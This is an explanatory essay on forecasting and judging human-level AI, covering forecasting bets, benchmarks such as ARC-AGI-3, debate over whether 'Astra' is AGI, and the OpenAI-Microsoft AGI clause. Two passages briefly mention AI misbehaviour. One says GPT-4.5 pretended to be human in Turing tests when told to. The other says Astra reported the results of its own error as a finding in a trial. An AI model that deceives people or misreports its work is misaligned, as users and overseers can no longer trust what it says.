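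None of Jones and Bergen's results meets the rules of Kurzweil's bet, because their games were far too short. In October 2025, forecasters on *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. They may have thought his rules fairly easy. That month, the median date on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029, which implies a noticeably lower chance than 85% that an AI would pass before 2030. Forecasters gave an AI only a 13% chance of passing Suleyman's money-making test before 2030.

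A commenter on Manifold's *AGI When?* argues that Kurzweil should lose under a strict reading of the rules, because nobody will train an AI to lie as much as the test requires. This seems too pessimistic, since GPT-4.5 pretended to be a person when Jones and Bergen simply told it to. But a developer could make its models refuse such instructions, and then Kurzweil might lose even if the models were capable of passing the test.

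### The bet for 2027

The other well-known bet ends on 31 December 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wins his bet with Gary Marcus if AI can do at least eight. Marcus would then give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage would give $20,000, so he needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. Forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* once put his chances at 17%.

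The judges haven't ruled on any of the tasks, but the evidence for some is much better than for others.

| Task | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Turn written proofs into a form that computers can check | Very strong, though the agreed test is 20 successes out of 20 |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Strong in mathematics, if the judges accept that as science |
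| Master almost any new video game within hours | Strong for small puzzle games |
| Follow a new film, and know when to laugh | Partial |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Partial |
| Write obituaries without inventing facts | Depends on how reliable the judges want it to be |
| Write legal briefs without inventing cases | Depends on how reliable the judges want it to be |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Depends on how reliable the judges want it to be |
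| Write a Pulitzer-calibre book | Weak |
| Write an Oscar-calibre screenplay | Weak |

If the judges reject the book and the screenplay, Brundage needs all eight of the other tasks. Even if each had an independent 95% chance of success, his chance of getting all eight would be only 66%. The reliability tasks are a real obstacle, since the best model on Surge AI's tax assignments seldom meets 95% of the requirements.

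Marcus and Brundage avoided the problem with the Atari game by counting a task if it is feasible at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if no company has wanted to do it. They also left out physical tasks and required that the successes not come from ten completely separate systems. This flexibility makes the result depend heavily on the judges. The list is also a poor test of whether AI has reached the level of a typical adult, because by Marcus and Brundage's own count, ordinary adults could do only four of the ten tasks.

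### Choosing an event to forecast

A good event to forecast is easy to check, clear, hard to game and early enough for people to prepare, but no criterion for human-level AI does well on all four.

| Criterion | Cost | Clarity | Resistance to gaming | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute Turing test | Low | High, once the rules fix a pass mark | Low | Long |
| Two-hour adversarial test | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Probably long |
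| Six-month friendship test | High | Moderate | Moderate | Uncertain |
| Major discovery | Low for outsiders | High for a proof, low for who did the work | High | Uncertain |
| Freelance projects | Moderate | High with human evaluators | Moderate | Moderate |
| Trials in undisclosed jobs | Very high | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| World growth of 10% a year | Almost nothing | High | Very high | None |

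The short Turing test gives the earliest warning, but mostly because it is easy to pass. When GPT-4.5 passed, AI agents could complete hardly any of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, so treating that pass as the arrival of human-level AI would have been premature.

A growth criterion, by contrast, might be met too late. Statisticians already measure growth, and no company can fake it for the whole world, but the upheaval would be well under way by the time it reached 10%. On Metaculus, a small group of 35 forecasters expected the world economy to be growing by about 7.4% a year five years after AGI arrives. If they are right, a system could meet the site's conditions for AGI and growth would still be below Nadella's benchmark five years later.

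Freelance projects are the best compromise at present. The professionals' work for the Remote Labor Index cost about $150,000 in total, a small sum for a large laboratory, and the index's automation rate gives forecasters something to predict every few months. But these projects are only part of paid work, so the rate should be one of several targets.

Frequent results also let forecasters correct themselves. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% success would rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model. The experts learned within weeks that progress was faster than they had expected, whereas their median date of 2050 for AGI may go untested for decades.

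A forecaster could give dates for a series of events, such as an automation rate of 80% on projects, success in half of a random sample of undisclosed jobs, and world economic growth of 5%. If the first happened on time and the second didn't, the likely obstacle would be something that jobs require and projects leave out, such as dealing with clients or learning over several months. The forecaster should then move the date for growth later too.

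## The dispute over whether human-level AI has arrived

Some people in the AI industry think human-level AI has already arrived, although forecasters who expect it in 2030 or 2050 assume it hasn't. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he thought people would later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

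Neither man said what he meant by AGI or what result would count as reaching it. Brockman was also less definite than the headlines suggested. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that the model to cross "most people's AGI threshold" might be Astra, the one before it or the one after it. Huang had already made his claim in March, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*. If he was right then, AGI did not arrive with Astra.

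Brockman's colleagues gave different answers. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese analysis, reports that about a week earlier Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the company was not quite at AGI but by the end of the year would have an internal system he would call AGI. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, put progress towards AGI at 80%.

Fortune (2026) reports that Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang clearly did. OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 Nvidia chips, and *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) notes that Huang's post promised many more. A chip seller would be happy to announce AGI whether or not it had arrived, so such an announcement is only weak evidence that it has.

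### What Astra's tests measured

A week after the release, the AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed since Turing. Nobody had tried Astra on several of these tests. The available scores were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

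Brockman emphasised Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player must work out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The score therefore depends on whether the player wins and how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve every game.

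Earlier in 2026, the best models could hardly play ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Astra's best scores were 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another.

| Reasoning effort | Only the model's notes kept | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
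| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

A model reasons privately before each move. ARC Prize's standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, discards this reasoning between requests, so the model carries forward only the notes it chose to write. OpenAI had already complained about this in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which explains that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game afresh at every move and could no longer see its oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize's other setup for Astra makes both changes.

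Astra did far better with more effort when it had only its notes to go on, but effort made little difference once it could keep its reasoning. This suggests that in the standard setup it spent much of its effort rediscovering things it had already worked out.

The standard setup is fair for comparing models with each other. The higher score is fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the people in ARC Prize's tests could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup too, but few people would do well if they forgot what they had been thinking before every move.

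OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so Astra is well above a typical adult at learning this kind of game. Learning such games is still a narrow ability. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and does not claim that Astra is AGI. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

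### The argument from fair comparison

The most careful case for arrival came out seven months before Astra. In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, whose four authors work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Individual people have general intelligence, although nobody knows everything or can do every mental task.
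2. We credit other people with it because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
3. We should judge machines by the same standard.
4. Language models show at least as much breadth and depth as we would ask of a person.
5. So if individual people have general intelligence, current language models have it too.

To support the fourth step, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest is adequate conversation and basic literacy. The second is expert performance, such as a gold medal at an academic olympiad or PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any people achieve. Chen and colleagues thought the best models had reached the first two tiers, and the mathematical results of autumn 2026 have since strengthened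 the case for the third.

Some who argue that human-level AI has arrived answer objections by pointing to similar limitations elsewhere. They compare models' confident false statements to people's false memories. They respond to the objection that models have no bodies by noting that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. They also compare models, which act only when asked, to the Oracle of Delphi, which did the same.

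The first step is right, so a human-level machine can make mistakes and need not outperform every specialist. The third step is less secure, because "the same standard" can mean the same level of ability or the same amount of evidence. A machine should not need more ability than a person to qualify, but it is fair to ask for more evidence of that ability, because we already know a great deal about people. A woman who passes a law exam can almost certainly also remember last week's meeting and notice that a client is upset, while a machine that passes the same exam may be unable to do either.

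Bayes' rule shows how much the starting probability can matter. If 95% of adults have the ordinary range of mental abilities, an observer can be 95% confident that a stranger has them before the stranger says a word. An observer who starts by giving a machine only a 10% chance needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 171 to reach the same confidence, because the odds must rise from 1:9 to 19:1. Chen and colleagues are right that we accept weak evidence from people, but it doesn't follow that the same evidence is enough for a machine.

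### Objections to the argument

Vannacci goes further in a letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind* (2026). He argues that we know how language models work, since their makers designed them to predict text, and that this explains their behaviour without any need for intelligence. To establish AGI, he says, someone would have to show behaviour that this mechanism can't fully explain. That standard is too strict, because a complete account of the brain would presumably explain all human behaviour in terms of cells and chemistry, and people would still be intelligent. Knowing that a model predicts text also tells us very little about what it can do. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says that even the people who built these systems don't understand why they succeeded.

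The philosopher Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, pointed out an inconsistency in Chen and colleagues' argument. They first describe AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They later call it anthropocentric bias to require a body, although controlling a body is partly a cognitive task. Story is right, but Chen and colleagues could easily fix this by limiting their claim to mental skills that don't involve movement, as Hendrycks and colleagues do.

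Learning is a more serious problem. Children learn language from a tiny fraction of the text that models need, and Joscha Bach, an AI researcher whom Musser interviewed, says that a truly intelligent system wouldn't have to learn from the whole internet. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who needed one year. That is a good answer if the question is what a system can do now, but a poor one if the system has to keep learning, as an employee does, because a slow learner would never catch up. Astra's efficiency in the ARC games is some evidence that a model can learn a new task quickly after very extensive training.

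Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the term AGI, which originally meant flexible and reliable competence in new situations. The three cite an experiment in which people and language models judged how reliable news sources were. They often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still answered confidently. This objection is better than a general complaint that models work differently from people, because it identifies a difference that will cause mistakes. Astra made a similar mistake in Epoch AI's trial, when it reported the results of its own error as a finding.

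Other parts of their reply are now out of date. They describe models as brittle in unfamiliar settings. Models did score below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 that spring, partly because of the setup, but the description doesn't fit Astra's performance on the same games in September. Their figures for AI's economic effects were published between 2023 and 2025, before agents could do much freelance work.

Two years earlier, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had raised a more basic doubt. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (2024), she wrote that AI researchers hotly dispute whether AGI means anything coherent, even though companies and governments make important decisions based on what they think it will bring. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical reply to Chen and colleagues, also criticises their question more than their answer, and objects that they slip from "general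 intelligence" to "AGI". If Mitchell's doubt is justified, neither "AGI has arrived" nor "AGI has not arrived" means anything until the speaker defines AGI. With a definition, the question usually has an answer, so her doubt is a reason to give one rather than to stop asking.

### Jagged AGI and ability profiles

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, defines AGI as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer. He calls Claude Fable 5.2 "Jagged AGI" because it meets this standard in many tasks but falls well short in parts of others. This unevenness used to show up as simple errors and invented facts, but he finds it harder to describe in Fable 5.2.

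Mollick asked the model, for example, to recreate the poet W. H. Auden's notoriously difficult 1941 literature course and make it enjoyable. It researched the 35 major works on the syllabus, annotated poems with Auden's own published remarks, and built a website that Mollick thinks would have taken people months. But the first version was a joyless 15-week course with tests, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. It also explained the rhythm of poems confidently without taking into account what Auden had said about them. The model fixed each problem within minutes of Mollick's complaint, but never detected one by itself.

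Mollick isn't sure whether to blame the model's taste or his own instructions for this. A human designer might also have misjudged what he wanted, though few would have suggested a game about bells to a business professor. His examples are demonstrations chosen by one expert user, so they illustrate jaggedness better than they measure how common it is.

An ability profile measures it by giving a separate score for each kind of ability. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-5, despite its total of 57%, had a critical weakness in storing long-term memories. They have published scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so nobody should treat 57% as the score of current systems. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose ten faculties:

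- perception, attention, memory and learning
- reasoning, problem-solving and generation (producing speech, text or actions)
- metacognition (knowing what one knows), executive function and social cognition

According to Huxiu, they judged in a March 2026 paper that leading models are better than most people at mathematics, recalling facts and recognising patterns, but worse at learning from new experience, keeping track of long conversations and reading social situations. DeepMind also offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties it thought most lacked them.

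Such a profile depends partly on whether written notes count as memory. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system stores memories inside the model or on a scratchpad is a detail, and that the scratchpad has worked surprisingly well. For judging ability, he is right as long as the notes work, but Astra's 62.7% shows that they don't always.

DeepMind's earlier scale is meant to give a whole system a single level, which is awkward given recent results on paid work. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons with professionals on office tasks, which suggests it was at least Competent (level with the median skilled adult) at those. The much newer Fable 5.2 matched or beat the professional on only 41% of freelance projects, which suggests it is somewhat below Competent at those. A profile can report both results, but a single level depends on how many tasks of each kind the testers include.

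A profile of an AI's abilities is also more useful to most people than a yes-or-no answer about whether it is human-level. A clinic that wants an AI to take patients' histories needs to know about its memory and social cognition, but not its mathematics score. Some decisions do require a yes or no, though, and for several years OpenAI had a contract that depended on such an answer.

### OpenAI's definition and the Microsoft clause

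Astra is not AGI by the definition in OpenAI's own charter, so Brockman was wrong by his company's standard, though he may have been right by another. The charter requires AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Astra did acceptable work on about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and it can't do physical work without a robot.

The definition mattered financially because of OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, which began with a $1 billion investment in 2019. As Huxiu describes the original terms, Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. The clause was meant to keep something so important from being one company's private property, but the contract never clearly defined AGI. In 2023 the companies reportedly added a financial trigger, a profit of around $100 billion.

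The October 2025 revision added the panel of experts. Scientific American reported that it also gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any made after AGI. In February 2026 the two companies said that the definition and the process had not changed.

OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms two months later. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* sets out the agreement of 27 April 2026, which gives Microsoft a non-exclusive licence until 2032. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026) and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both concluded from that phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied. Brockman confirmed this at the Astra briefing, where, according to Huxiu, he said that AGI was no longer tied to the agreement and had become more of a concept about OpenAI's mission.

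The end of the clause makes OpenAI's claims about AGI less informative. Under the October 2025 terms, declaring AGI would have cost Microsoft money and gone before a panel, so OpenAI would have had to defend the claim to people with reason to doubt it. By September 2026, Brockman could announce an AGI era without consequences and without anyone having to check. Altman's recent description of AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term" is fair when applied to such a claim.

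### Have the goalposts moved?

People who think AGI is here often accuse their opponents of changing the criteria once machines meet them. A friend told the *Scientific American* writer Deni Ellis Béchard that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that whenever machines master something that seemed uniquely human, people downgrade it to a mechanical skill. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* makes a similar charge against the AI industry. Forrester had published its own definition of AGI 13 months earlier and says that Astra now meets it.

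The usual reply to the charge of moving the goalposts is that a test can turn out to be a poor proxy, as chess did when narrow programs beat the best players. Similarly, a doctor who finds that a flu test often comes back positive for healthy people should stop relying on it, and doing so doesn't change what counts as having flu.

This reply is good when the critic can say what the test missed, and better when the critic said so beforehand. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, although Semafor presented the test as one that would warn when true AGI arrived. ARC Prize was therefore consistent in declining to call Astra AGI in September. It also admitted that it had wrongly predicted that people would keep needing fewer actions than AI. Marcus answered Huang by citing the ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage had agreed on for their bet, without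 reference to Astra.

ARC Prize's planned next benchmark is harder to defend as a test of human-level AI. The organisation is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI helps to build better AI. These abilities are important to watch for, but very few adults could build a better AI, so failing such a test would be almost no evidence that a system falls short of a typical adult.

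Some researchers have also lowered the standard for human-level AI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig said in 2023 that AGI was already here, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas now suggests to Musser that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine gains a much broader capacity by mastering it. Yet GPT-4, released in 2023, scored only 27% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. Although a standard that GPT-4 could meet reasonably tests whether a system is general, it is a poor test of whether the system matches people.

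People who dismiss every test after a machine passes it are fairly accused of moving the goalposts, because no result could change their minds. Critics who reject all the existing tests should say in advance what they would accept, as Marcus and Brundage did.

### Giving up the comparison with people

Some researchers want to stop using people as the standard for AI. In August 2026, José Hernández-Orallo, Katherine Collins and colleagues published *The next Turing tests* in *Science*. According to the University of Cambridge's summary, *Beyond the Turing Test* (not the 2023 essay on jobs with the same title), they would stop asking whether AI can imitate, match or replace a person and ask three other questions instead. The first, "diversity", is whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role. The second, "partnership", is whether working with it empowers people or makes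 them lose skills. The third, "systemicity", is whether using it benefits society as a whole over time.

A test of human-level ability would compare an AI tutor's explanations with a good teacher's. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues would also want to know whether pupils could still solve problems without the tutor a year later, and what happened to children whose schools couldn't afford it. A brilliant tutor that did everyone's homework would do badly on partnership, but a simple program that made pupils practise their weakest topics might do well.

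*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) similarly recommends that researchers pursue more specific and more varied goals, chosen by a wider range of people. If the field needs one unifying goal, the paper proposes supporting and benefiting human beings. Even Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point".

These are good reasons not to build AI just to resemble people, and they suggest better questions for schools and hospitals to ask before buying it. But the comparison with people is still necessary. An accountant deciding whether to retrain needs to know whether AI can do her job as well as she can, and a government planning for unemployment needs to know how many other jobs it can do.
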